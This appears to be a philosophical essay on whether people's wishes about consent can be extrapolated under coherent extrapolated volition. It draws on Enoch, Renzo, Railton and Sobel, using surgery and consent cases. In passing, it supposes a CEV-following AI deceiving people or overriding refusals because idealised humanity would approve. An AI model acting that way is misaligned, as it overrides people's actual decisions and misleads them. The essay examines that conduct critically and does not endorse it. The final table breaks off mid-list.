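# Can preferences about consent be coherently extrapolated? Consent within coherent extrapolated volition

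## What are extrapolated volition and consent, and why might they conflict?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Roughly, the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish they were, and should act where those extrapolated wishes strongly agree.

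Consent is a person's permission for something that would otherwise wrong them, such as an operation or someone else driving their car. People also have wishes about consent. They want surgeons to ask first, they want their refusals to count, and some want doctors to overrule them in an emergency. An AI that followed CEV would have to extrapolate these wishes too, and it isn't obvious that the result would be usable.

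Hardly anyone has written on exactly this problem. On the *Consent* topic page of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, JenniferRM calls consent foundational to practical ethical systems such as medical ethics. But the page, last updated in March 2026, lists only three posts.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

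Yudkowsky lists six things a helper who knows the diamond is in box B could do: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn from it. He doesn't rank them, because he only needs to show that Fred's literal request doesn't fully capture what Fred wants. But the ranking is central to the question of consent. Advising Fred or opening the boxes leaves the choice with him. Moving the diamond gives him what he wanted in the box he asked for, but he never learns that someone else intervened.

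*Extrapolation* means working out a person's volition from a model of their present mind. The better-informed, more reflective person it describes is their *idealised self*. In the box example, extrapolation requires only one extra fact. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks him what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. Different possible versions of Fred would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself.

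### The clauses of the definition

The 2004 text defines CEV in a string of clauses, each of which changes the question that the AI asks about a person.

"Knew more" applies to the diamond example. "Thought faster" applies to a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see a neater way with three ropes and a teddy bear after another week of thought. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking smarter.

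Yudkowsky illustrates the clause "were more the people we wished we were" with Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up the rest. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Few people will object to the result, but this clause changes Fred's character as well as his information, so it poses a greater problem for consent than the earlier clauses do.

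"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should model people as they influence one another, not as each would develop in isolation. Under the next clause, the AI should act only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges"; if humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait. Wishes must also "cohere rather than interfere", and their strength and clarity count as well as the number of people who hold them. The last two clauses apply to the procedure itself, which should use only the desires that a person would want it to use, and may rewrite or replace itself if people would prefer something else.

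### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolation can go badly in several ways, and Yudkowsky offers three measures of how badly, which he admits are ad hoc.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on quantum randomness or on something too complicated to compute, your volition is spread over wanting the banana and not wanting it.

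*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Suppose that if you got a banana tomorrow, you wouldn't want it, but if you didn't get one, you would complain indignantly that you wanted one. Nobody could please you, even by predicting your reactions better. Fred can also be muddled about his boxes if he refuses to consider that the diamond could be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet is bewildered and angry when box A turns out to be empty.

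*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to you as you are now. Your actual decision is "ground zero". At short distance, you would readily agree with the volition once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it looked obvious in hindsight, as with the verdict on Fred and Steve. At long distance, you would find it completely incomprehensible.

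Yudkowsky calls the combination of spread and muddle "chaos". When there is too much of it, a young AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

Yudkowsky treats the wishes of a distant extrapolated self as a better basis for prohibitions than for positive plans. He imagines far-future selves who will probably (he puts it at 80%) attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons that no one alive could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. In a way this rule respects refusal, but the refusal is the one a distant self would make. The rule gives no special weight to a present person who says no to the AI.

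### An initial dynamic, and not for a first AI

Yudkowsky offered CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure that would determine what arrangement people would prefer and then be replaced by it. The successor might be another extrapolation procedure, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all. Before he finished the essay, he moved his own rules about influence, including the cheesecake rule, out of the core of the proposal. He thought they belonged to a pleasant world that CEV might choose, and that building them in from the start could make the procedure too hard to revise.

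His later account is more cautious. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a now-defunct explanatory wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed much of the material on AI, describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if its makers can aim it perfectly at a very complicated target. The page considers CEV much too hard for a first AI because the mission is open-ended, the goal refers back to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" hides value judgements that someone would have to teach the machine. It recommends building a limited, task-directed system first and suggests CEV as something a project's members might agree on for their second. Some newer work treats CEV mainly as a precursor. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, lists it as one but does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent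 endpoint.

### What consent does

Someone late for a flight asks to borrow your car, and you agree. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses this case to state the part of the theory of consent that philosophers accept. You had a right that the other person not take your car, and they had a matching duty. By consenting, you waive the right and end the duty. This removes only the wrong that you, as the holder of the right, can remove. Taking the car might still be wrong for other reasons, for instance if the trip is trivial and your family badly needs the car that week.

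On the usual account, which owes a lot to medical ethics, saying yes counts as valid consent only if the person is competent to decide, understands the relevant information, and is free from improper pressure. A patient's signature is not valid consent if the patient is delirious, the surgeon hid the risks, or a relative used threats to get it. The information condition is hard to apply in practice because people often can't know how something will turn out for them. Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, considers this problem in connection with abortion.

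Philosophers disagree about what consent consists of. On the *mental state view*, which Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan defend, you consent as soon as you waive your claim in your own mind, and telling the other person only informs them that you have. On the *behavioural view*, which Joseph Raz, David Owens and Tom Dougherty hold in various forms, you haven't consented until you communicate it. Dougherty compares consent with promising, which needs communication, while Alexander and Ferzan compare it with abandoning property, which they think does not. Renzo points out that each comparison assumes the view it is meant to support.

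Renzo starts instead from why anyone would want the power to consent. He argues that it serves people's autonomy by letting them pursue their plans without having to be wronged along the way. If you consent, a surgeon can operate on you and a neighbour can come in to water your plants without wronging you. This counts against the strictest behavioural view, on which consent fails unless the other person understands the message, because your permission would then depend on whether your email landed in a spam folder.

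A weaker version, from Victor Tadros, requires only that you *try* to communicate. Renzo objects with the case of a parent who watches on a security camera as an estranged son goes to take money from the car. The parent can't reach him and silently waives the claim, so as not to become the victim of a theft. Renzo thinks the waiver works, though he admits others will disagree. He holds that full consent needs both the mental state and a recipient who is sensitive to it. If the recipient isn't, as with the son, the consent is defective and something is still owed, perhaps an apology or an explanation.

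The dispute matters for a machine that could read minds, though Renzo isn't writing about AI. Such a machine might be able to detect consent without asking anybody if the mental state view is right, but on the behavioural view, reading minds would never be enough. On either view, consent depends on the person's actual mental state or behaviour, so a forecast that Fred would waive his claim if he knew more is not a waiver.

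### Consent, hypothetical consent and later approval

People use the word "consent" loosely for several things. Suppose that Ruth arrives at hospital with a burst appendix, a surgeon explains the operation and its risks, and she agrees. That is *actual consent*. Suppose instead that she arrives unconscious and the surgeon operates because she would surely agree if she could speak. The surgeon is relying on *hypothetical consent*, the permission that a person would give under stated conditions but hasn't given. Now suppose that she is awake and competent, understands that she may die, and refuses, but the surgeon sedates her and operates anyway. A month later she says she is glad to be alive. Her gladness is *retrospective endorsement*, approval of a change by the person who results from it.

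Most people would say that the surgeon acted well by operating when Ruth was unconscious but wronged her by operating after she refused, even if she is equally grateful in both cases. So later gratitude doesn't justify an operation in the way permission does. Hypothetical consent justified operating in the emergency, when the surgeon couldn't ask Ruth and had no refusal to override, but it doesn't always justify the same operation in other circumstances.

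CEV relies on hypothetical choices, and it imagines much more than Ruth being awake. It relies on what she would choose if she were better informed, more reflective and closer to her own ideals than she has ever been.

### Where extrapolation and consent pull apart

Extrapolated volition is what people would say if they were better placed to judge, while consent depends on what they do say, or at least what they have actually decided. The difference matters little when Fred asks for box A but would be delighted to hear about box B. It matters a great deal if he hears about box B and still says no, because his extrapolated volition might favor the box he has refused.

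Consent is closer to extrapolated volition than it first looks, because it also requires information. A surgeon who hides the risks gets no valid permission, just as a helper who hands over the empty box gives no real help. But a surgeon who finds that a patient has misunderstood explains and asks again, whereas an extrapolating AI can add the missing facts to its model of the patient and use the model's answer instead of asking the patient. Refusal is a further difference, since a competent adult may turn down an operation for a bad reason or for no reason, and the surgeon must still not operate.

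Yudkowsky writes that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running each other's lives for their own good. He says genies need different precautions. Simple obedience is not enough, in his view, because a genie that warns Fred about a fatal wish and then grants it has not helped him, and whoever gave Fred the genie is close to a murderer.

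Both of his reasons concern defects in the helper, and an AI that extrapolated accurately and had no inclination to meddle would have neither. If consent only protected people against bad guessers, a good enough guesser could act without it. On an autonomy account like Renzo's, however, the claim over Ruth's body is hers to waive or keep, and a surgeon doesn't acquire it by accurately predicting what she would choose. Much of the disagreement about consent and CEV is over which of these accounts is right, or how far each is.

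CEV as written doesn't settle in advance whether consent is required. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with human aspirations, describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", meaning that the only test of correctness is what idealised humanity would want. In the paper's example, an AI following CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception. The paper doesn't discuss consent, but the same argument applies. A requirement to ask permission would stand only as long as idealised people wanted it to. Yudkowsky guessed that most extrapolated volitions might accept a world where people sometimes affect one another "even without the consent of the affected", though he left the decision to them.

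That makes *preferences about consent* unusually important. These are wishes about when others must ask permission, when they must accept a refusal, and when they may overrule it. If these wishes can be coherently extrapolated, CEV may be able to treat consent as one more thing that people want. Whether they can be is three separate questions.

One question is whether a preference about consent is still well defined after extrapolation. Ruth now insists that doctors always ask for her consent. Learning a great deal of medicine may make her relax this rule, while learning the history of doctors who overrode their patients may make her stricter. If the answer depends on which she learns first, her extrapolated volition has "spread", meaning that "what Ruth would want" doesn't pick out a single rule.

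Another is *consistency within a person*. A patient might not want to hear a grim diagnosis, be furious to learn that doctors had hidden one, and resent being asked whether she wants to know, because the question itself suggests bad news. This is muddle of the kind in the banana example. Arbital's page considers a milder inconsistency, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One of its suggestions for helping such a person is to let them choose their own toppings and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. But when the inconsistent preference is about who gets to choose, letting the person choose already favors one of the conflicting preferences.

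The remaining question is about coherence between people, which is mainly what "coherent" refers to in CEV. Yudkowsky defines it as strong agreement among many people's volitions, without muddle, spread or strong opposition. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that people often use "CEV" loosely for one person's idealised wishes. It also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "coherent" is an instruction to the AI to act only on the parts that cohere, not a promise that the result will be coherent.

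Consent theory offers limited help with groups because it has mostly concerned individuals. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes itself as the start of a formal study of how a society's consent could follow from that of its members. Two people can each have definite and consistent wishes that are opposed to each other. One may want never to be changed without being asked, while the other wants to be rescued whatever he says at the time. An AI could treat each of them as they wish, as long as no single action affected them both.

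## Can the agreement of an idealised self count as consent?

In the example Arbital uses to introduce extrapolated volition, a friend asks you for orange juice from the fridge. There is none left, so you bring lemonade, because you imagine he would ask for that if he could see into the fridge. You have acted on a request he never made. He probably won't mind, and if you guessed wrong, he can refuse the drink.

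Philosophers usually discuss cases with higher stakes. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) begins with a case like Ruth's emergency operation, in which an unconscious patient will die without a blood transfusion that she would accept if awake. In another of Enoch's cases, loosely based on one of John Stuart Mill's, you are about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Someone who doesn't share your language grabs you because the interpreter won't arrive in time to warn you. This case goes further because you are awake and objecting, but holding you back still seems permissible, since you would stop if you knew the bridge was unsafe.

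If imagined agreement can do this much, perhaps the agreement of a fully idealised self could do more.

### The ideal adviser

Philosophers developed the most detailed accounts of idealised selves to explain what is good for a person, rather than what she consents to. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Getting what she wants wouldn't benefit her. Yet it is appealing to think that a person's good depends on something in her, because otherwise, as Loeb (1995) points out in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, it is hard to see why she should take an interest in it. An obvious compromise is to base her good on what she would want if she knew more.

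But a fully informed person might want things that are no use to the actual woman, such as time to work on a mathematical problem she couldn't follow. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed a version that avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) summarises Railton's view as the claim that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Other philosophers call this adviser the "Ideal Advisor". The bride's adviser knows how the marriage would go and would want her to stop wanting it.

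Like Railton's definition of a person's good, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) consults an improved version of an actual mind. But it doesn't follow from Railton's definition that anyone may stop a wedding because the bride's idealised self disapproves of it. To count an idealised self's approval as consent, one has to show that this approval can also make it permissible to do something to the actual person.

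### "No contract at all"

The best-known argument against treating an idealised self's agreement as consent comes from Ronald Dworkin's criticism of John Rawls. Rawls had defended his principles of justice as the ones people would agree to in an imaginary "original position", where nobody knows their own place in society. Dworkin replied in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker form of one.

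Enoch restates the point for consent. Consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. If I have let you use my property, I can't complain when you do. But if I merely would have let you, I haven't used my power, and it is hard to see how it could have changed anything. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent with telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions, or giving a medal to someone who would have won. Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, argues that if his students raid his bookshelf while he is at a conference, it is no defence that he might have lent them the books. He allows, however, that hypothetical consent sometimes justifies what people do, for instance in some cases of forgetfulness or distraction.

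There is also a worry that hypothetical consent is idle even where it seems to count. The unconscious patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live and has people and projects that she cares about. Those already look like reasons to give it to her. Enoch sets the argument out step by step:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
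3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Together, the two objections form a dilemma, which Enoch builds on a distinction drawn by Jeremy Waldron. Consent might matter because it engages a person's will or because it shows that the person has good reasons. In the first case, imagined consent fails because it engages nobody's will. In the second, imagined consent is unnecessary because one can appeal to the reasons directly.

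### Enoch's answer

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. By the same reasoning, chemical properties would explain nothing in biology, because they hold in virtue of physical ones. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological effect depends only on the substance being soluble, solubility explains the effect better than any one of the structures does. In the same way, the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, obedience to doctors, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible whichever of these was her reason, then it is permissible because she would have agreed.

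Enoch thinks this reply works for conditions such as "if she were conscious" and "if he were informed". It is weaker for "if he were rational" because, depending on what "rational" means, asking what a rational person would agree to may already mean asking what good reasons there are. Enoch isn't writing about AI, but this caveat matters for CEV, which improves people's thinking and character as well as their information.

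Dworkin's objection needs a different reply. Enoch proposes that an idealised response can legitimately replace an actual one only if it serves the purpose for which we wanted the actual one. Hypothetical water fails this test because people want water to quench their thirst. In a 2005 paper, which Gwern's post *Against utilitarianism* quotes, Enoch makes a related point with a watch. It makes sense to check the batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to correct. Consent is more like a watch that sets the time than one that tracks it. Once Ruth is competent and informed, her yes gives the surgeon permission to operate rather than reporting that the surgeon already has it.

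To examine what people want actual consent for, Enoch compares patients who all need blood. One is a Christian Scientist who objects to transfusions on religious grounds, and another objects because needles terrify him. Each is either conscious and refusing, or unconscious but certain to refuse if awake. A third patient is unconscious but would happily accept. Enoch finds it clearly worse to treat the Christian Scientist than the anxious patient, even if both are unconscious.

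Neither patient would have agreed if awake, so that can't explain the difference between the two cases. Full rationality doesn't explain it either, because both might then agree: Enoch stipulates that the Christian Scientist would lose her faith and the other patient his phobia. Nor does later gratitude, because he thinks the difference would remain even if the Christian Scientist were perfectly happy afterwards.

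Enoch argues that the depth of the objection explains this. The anxious patient may see his fear as something alien that he would like to be rid of. The Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal: she wants to have that desire and to be guided by it. Enoch takes this use of desires about desires from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Treating her against a commitment so close to the core of her self is, in Enoch's words, "a kind of an assault on the self". He calls the value at stake *non-alienation*, which people have when their lives fit the commitments they identify with.

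He contrasts this with a family dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. He tells her that he understands the risks, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy because the decision is his, even though none of his deep commitments involves salt. Enoch calls this *sovereignty*, which means having the last say within one's own area.

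| Patient | Does treatment violate a deep commitment? | Does it override the patient's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, would agree | No | No |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | No | No |
| Unconscious, Christian Scientist | Yes | No |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | No | Yes |
| Conscious, Christian Scientist | Yes | Yes |

Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because what a person would agree to under suitable conditions may show what she is deeply committed to. It can't serve sovereignty, because if the salt is Enoch's to decide about and he has decided, what he would decide under other conditions is irrelevant. Dworkin is therefore right about sovereignty, while the doctors treating the unconscious patient rely on non-alienation.

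Respecting someone's sovereignty may require a little interpretation. If a composer seems to have made a slip in her score, correcting it may well respect her authority over the piece. But if she insists that the note is right, nobody can plausibly justify overruling her by appealing to her sovereignty, whatever they say about her deeper musical aims.

Enoch thinks sovereignty matters enormously in sex, and that this is why no account of what someone would have agreed to can override an actual no. He thinks it also matters a great deal in politics. A dictatorship that governed in line with all its subjects' deep commitments would still be a dictatorship if they had no say. A superintelligence that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition is uncomfortably close to that example. A defender of CEV can reply that CEV was never meant to create consent. Arbital presents it as an answer to what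 it is to help someone, or a large group of people. That seems a fair description, but it leaves open whether the help needs permission.

### Which commitments does an idealised self keep?

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" in Yudkowsky's definition fits non-alienation well. Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred that Fred himself condemns. The clause removes that hatred from Fred's volition, much as Enoch discounts the patient's needle phobia.

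More knowledge and better reasoning can also remove things that a person does identify with. Suppose extrapolation turns the Christian Scientist into someone who has recognised that her religion is false and cheerfully accepts the blood. This new person's agreement doesn't make the transfusion fit the actual woman's commitments. So an idealised self's agreement may fail to serve even non-alienation, and this is more likely the more the idealisation has changed the person.

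Enoch finds some cases hard to judge even without much idealisation. In one, a sincere but weak-willed Christian Scientist would beg for a transfusion if he were awake and dying. If he does wake up and beg, Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly treat him, perhaps because the decision is his. If he stays unconscious, the prediction that he would beg favours treatment, but his deep commitment counts against it. Enoch says he doesn't know which should take priority. CEV would probably give priority to the commitment, assuming the man wishes he were stronger-willed.

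A commitment can also be deep for bad reasons. A woman might be wholeheartedly committed to doing whatever doctors tell her because doctors have always treated people like her with contempt. Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, later argued that a preference isn't autonomous if an injustice helped cause it in the relevant way, and considered what this means for consent based on such a preference. An AI trying to serve non-alienation would thus need to know where each commitment came from as well as how deep it goes. Enoch notes that we may not want even a state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments.

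### The conditional fallacy

When idealisation removes what made a preference matter, it produces an error that philosophers call the conditional fallacy. Shope (1978) gave the classic account of it. For example, suppose someone defines "the fridge light is on" as "if you opened the door, you would see the light on". The definition is wrong because opening the door turns the light on. The mistake is to explain a statement by what would happen under some condition, while overlooking that the condition would change whether the statement is true. Shope thought the fallacy also occurred in ethics, for example in Rawls's definition of "good".

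In *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, Hyun uses Robert Johnson's explanation of the conditional fallacy to criticise a theory of what people have reason to do. Hyun's counterexample is Mrs. Prideful, who would lose all her ordinary motivations, even the motivation to eat when hungry, if she realised she was dealing with someone far more rational than she is. A theory that bases her reasons on what she would want after such an encounter will fail to account for her reason to eat now.

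Neither Shope nor Hyun applies this to consent, but it carries over easily. Suppose Ruth, a professional singer, wants surgeons to ask her before every procedure because she can't tell whether they have thought about her voice. Being asked lets her find out what the surgeon is planning and gives her a chance to object. Now suppose an AI extrapolates a Ruth who knows everything the AI knows, including the plan, the alternatives and the odds. She would learn nothing from being asked and would happily do without it. If the AI goes by what this Ruth would want *for herself*, it will conclude that nobody needs to ask the actual Ruth. But the actual Ruth knows none of these things and still needs to be asked as much as ever.

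Railton's adviser seems to solve this problem. The AI should find out what all-knowing Ruth would want *for the actual patient*, who is still ignorant and still a singer. As the adviser, all-knowing Ruth can see that the patient doesn't know what is going on, and may well want the surgeon to ask the patient.

Enoch suggests the same switch in a footnote, in response to an example from Japa Pallikkathayil. An absent colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. Imagining his answer means imagining that you have asked, and he cares about being asked. His ideal adviser can instead consider the situation in which nobody has asked him, and recommend that you leave the book where it is.

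How far this helps Ruth depends on why she wants to be asked. If she only wants to avoid mistakes, the adviser would do better to tell the surgeon directly which procedure will spare her voice, since asking Ruth would be slower and might lead to a worse choice. Her preference to be asked is then lost again, and in that case perhaps it should be. But most patients probably also want the decision to be theirs, and an adviser who still shares that commitment will want the surgeon to ask Ruth even if she might choose badly.

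Enoch finds it very plausible that an ideal adviser would not want someone to have sex she hasn't actually consented to, because some of our deepest commitments about sex concern who has the final say. He is much less sure that advisers would say the same about other intrusions on the body, such as surgery.

Lillehammer's work suggests what an adviser might say there. He asks why anyone should seek consent from people whose choices are a poor guide to their own interests, such as some people with dementia, addiction or severe depression. Every ordinary patient might look like this to an all-knowing adviser. Some of his reasons would still apply to Ruth. Failing to ask her could distress her or show a lack of respect, and asking could help her get better at deciding. But these are mostly reasons to ask, and he points out that inviting someone's opinion is different from giving her the chance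 to refuse. An adviser moved only by reasons like these could tell the surgeon to consult Ruth and then operate whatever she says.

Another of Enoch's footnotes contains an awkward case for the repair. A patient deeply wants a transfusion because she wants to survive, but she believes that her religion forbids her to *consent* to one, though not necessarily to receive it. She might prefer that the doctors never ask. Enoch isn't sure what to say about her, and he suggests limiting the discussion to people whose reasons concern the thing they consent to and not the act of consenting. That is reasonable for his purposes, but CEV can't exclude such people, because preferences about consent are very often preferences about being asked.

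Even where the repair works, its results are lopsided. If Ruth's adviser says "ask her, and accept the answer", the surgeon has to go and ask, and the permission then comes from Ruth. If the adviser says "operate without asking", nobody with a right over Ruth's body has given permission. An ideal adviser can send the surgeon back to the actual patient but can't consent in her place, unless the actual Ruth has appointed it to do so. (Whether she could also refuse to have such an adviser modelled is a separate problem.)

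### Could anyone be fully informed?

All this assumes that a fully informed Ruth is possible and would have a settled view. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. An adviser has to know what various lives would be like for Ruth, and some of that knowledge may be available only to someone who lives them. Gwern's reconstruction of the argument distinguishes two ways an adviser could gain it. A *serial* adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all, so by the later lives she knows too much to experience them as Ruth would. An *amnesiac* adviser forgets each life before starting the next, so she experiences each one fresh, but her verdicts may contradict one another and she has no neutral position from which to choose between them.

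Being overruled might look different to such an adviser. A serial adviser who remembers a thousand lives, in hundreds of which surgeons ignored her refusal and all went well, may regard one more such operation as trivial. But Ruth has only one life, and she might never trust a doctor again. An amnesiac adviser might forgive the surgeon in one life and not in another.

Sobel also suspects that our limits help shape our values. Murphy (1999) quotes him on this and pairs the worry with Dworkin's doubt about whether the decisions of imaginary contractors can bind real people. Sobel even suggests that an ideal self might go insane, or find us so pathetic that it wished us dead. Gwern omits this from his reconstruction as obvious anthropomorphism, perhaps rightly, but a milder version is harder to dismiss. The repair for Ruth's case relied on an adviser who still cared that the patient had the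 final say, and a being who has never depended on anyone's honesty or skill might not care about that.

Rosati (1995) raises a related doubt about whether we can evaluate the lives open to us from any standpoint outside those lives. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, one of her two arguments starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that this connection can fail because full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, while she may hold ideals that conflict with them. The informed self's judgements may then have no authority for her when she asks what kind of person to be.

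Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are also part of her motivational system, so the theory can take them into account. CEV similarly extrapolates people's wishes to be better than they are. This doesn't settle whether her original ideals or her extrapolated ones should count, because extrapolation can change the ideals she would use to judge the changes.

Sobel's critics mostly argue that he demands too much. Gwern takes the key premise to be that the ideal self must never err, and rejects it because any agent following any moral theory may err in some situation. Without that premise, serial and amnesiac advisers can both be useful. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and breaking ties with a points system, which would give an accurate ranking, even if not a precise one. People already compare ice cream in a similar way. Anton Tupa doubts that an adviser needs to live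 a life to judge it, because he can't see how knowing what something is like is itself evaluative in any important sense. One reader of Gwern's post proposes that if some informed selves would choose one life and some another, the two lives are incomparable.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on LessWrong, suggests simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. A commenter there adds that philosophers use ideal advisers to explain what value is, whereas CEV only needs reliable advice about what to do.

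These replies are fairly good when the question is well-being, since people still see doctors even though doctors sometimes err. They help less with consent, because a roughly right forecast of Ruth's permission is not her permission. If half of her informed selves would let a surgeon overrule her and half would not, calling the options incomparable doesn't tell the surgeon what to do, and a majority vote among simulated Ruths is not a decision by Ruth. Enoch allows that hypothetical consent can serve as evidence, just as some Christians ask what Jesus would do without thinking that his doing it makes an act right. An idealised self's agreement could be excellent evidence of what would be good for Ruth, or of what she is most deeply committed to.

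Murphy suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. The ordinary cases that make hypothetical consent attractive all require adding only a little information. The person on the bridge lacks one fact, and the friend who wanted orange juice hasn't looked in the fridge.

### How far to extrapolate a friend

Yudkowsky's rule for people, that they should extrapolate a friend's volition only as far as the friend would readily agree, is also modest. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. This is close to Enoch's view that it is ludicrous to coerce people in the name of their own deeper commitments. Yudkowsky notes that society recognises exceptions, such as parents and children, but calls them dangerous.

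Stopping at what the friend would readily agree to avoids most of the difficulties with idealised selves. He keeps his commitments, nobody has to imagine him omniscient, and the helper can check the guess by telling him. Shemmer reaches a similar limit from the theory of well-being, arguing that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. Yudkowsky's "distance" also measures how hard a volition is to explain, but in CEV a long distance only weakens the case for acting on that volition.

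Yudkowsky based the rule on human failings and doesn't apply it to AI, writing that "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies". He is referring to the obedient genie that grants Fred's fatal wish after Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking back.

The example makes a good case for a genie that sometimes disobeys, but here disobeying would have meant declining a request. Enoch's salt example shows that even declining can infringe someone's sovereignty, though a dangerous wish is a much better reason to decline than a salty dinner. A genie that withholds a fatal wish still leaves Fred as he was, free to argue or to wish for something else. The example therefore does not support a genie that acts on Fred's body or mind after he has said no.

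## Can people's own wishes settle how, or whether, they are extrapolated?

Fred could avoid some of his trouble with the genie by telling it beforehand how to second-guess him. He might ask it to check his facts, ignore anything he wishes for while drunk, and leave his religion alone. If the genie followed these instructions, he would have less reason to complain when it didn't grant a wish as he stated it.

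Under one clause of CEV, the AI should use only the desires that people would want it to use. In Yudkowsky's wording, CEV extrapolates people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". This seems to give people a say in the procedure itself.

### Which desires count

The clause requires the AI to ask whether Fred wants a certain desire included in his volition before it asks what kind of AI that volition would want.

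To see why the order matters, suppose Ruth wants surgeons to ask before they operate, but she also tends to agree with anyone in a white coat. She is ashamed of this habit and wouldn't want anyone to rely on it. If the AI first settles which desires count, it leaves out her deference and concludes that surgeons should ask her and make sure she means her answer. If it first works out what all her desires imply, deference included, and then asks the resulting Ruth whether deference should count, she might say yes because a doctor told her it should.

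But the clause is about what Ruth *would* want counted, and finding that out already takes some extrapolation. The actual Ruth may never have thought about it, or may consider her deference good manners. A better-informed Ruth might see it differently, but someone has to decide how much to inform her and by what method. Ruth may have wishes about that too, and the AI would have to extrapolate her again to learn what she would wish on reflection.

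Yudkowsky addresses this regress in answering a reader who wondered whether the wisest people's volitions should count for more. He replies that the AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgements of wisdom. The order of evaluation, he says, can't be recursive, but it can be repeated until it reaches a steady state. For example, you can't ask how you would define the nonsense word "flongy" if you were flongier, because you would need the definition before you could begin. But you can ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then how that wiser self would define it, and so on, keeping track of how far each round takes you from your present self.

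This gets the process started, but only because the first round uses standards that Ruth didn't supply. The programmers chose "knew more" and "thought faster", and these phrases leave a lot unspecified. In an old LessWrong discussion of CEV, one commenter said he would make people wiser by sending them to LessWrong, and another pointed out that someone else would send them to church. The first commenter suggested that the AI could let people try both, but even then the order might matter.

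### When the repetition ends

Yudkowsky doesn't formalise the steady state, but doing so is easy. Let P be an extrapolation procedure, such as adding a few facts and a week's thought, or adding new knowledge and predicting the person's opinions after fifty years of growing up. Applying P to Ruth yields an idealised self. Let F(P) be the procedure that this self says the AI should use on the actual Ruth. P is *stable* for Ruth if F(P) = P, meaning that the self P yields would choose P. Starting from some procedure P₀, the AI can compute F(P₀), then F(F(P₀)), and continue until the answer stops changing.

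Suppose there are only two procedures to choose from. The short one adds the relevant facts and a week's thought, and the long one adds a century of study. Four patterns are then possible.

| The self from the short procedure names | The self from the long procedure names | Stable procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | Long only |
| Short | Short | Short only |
| Short | Long | Both |
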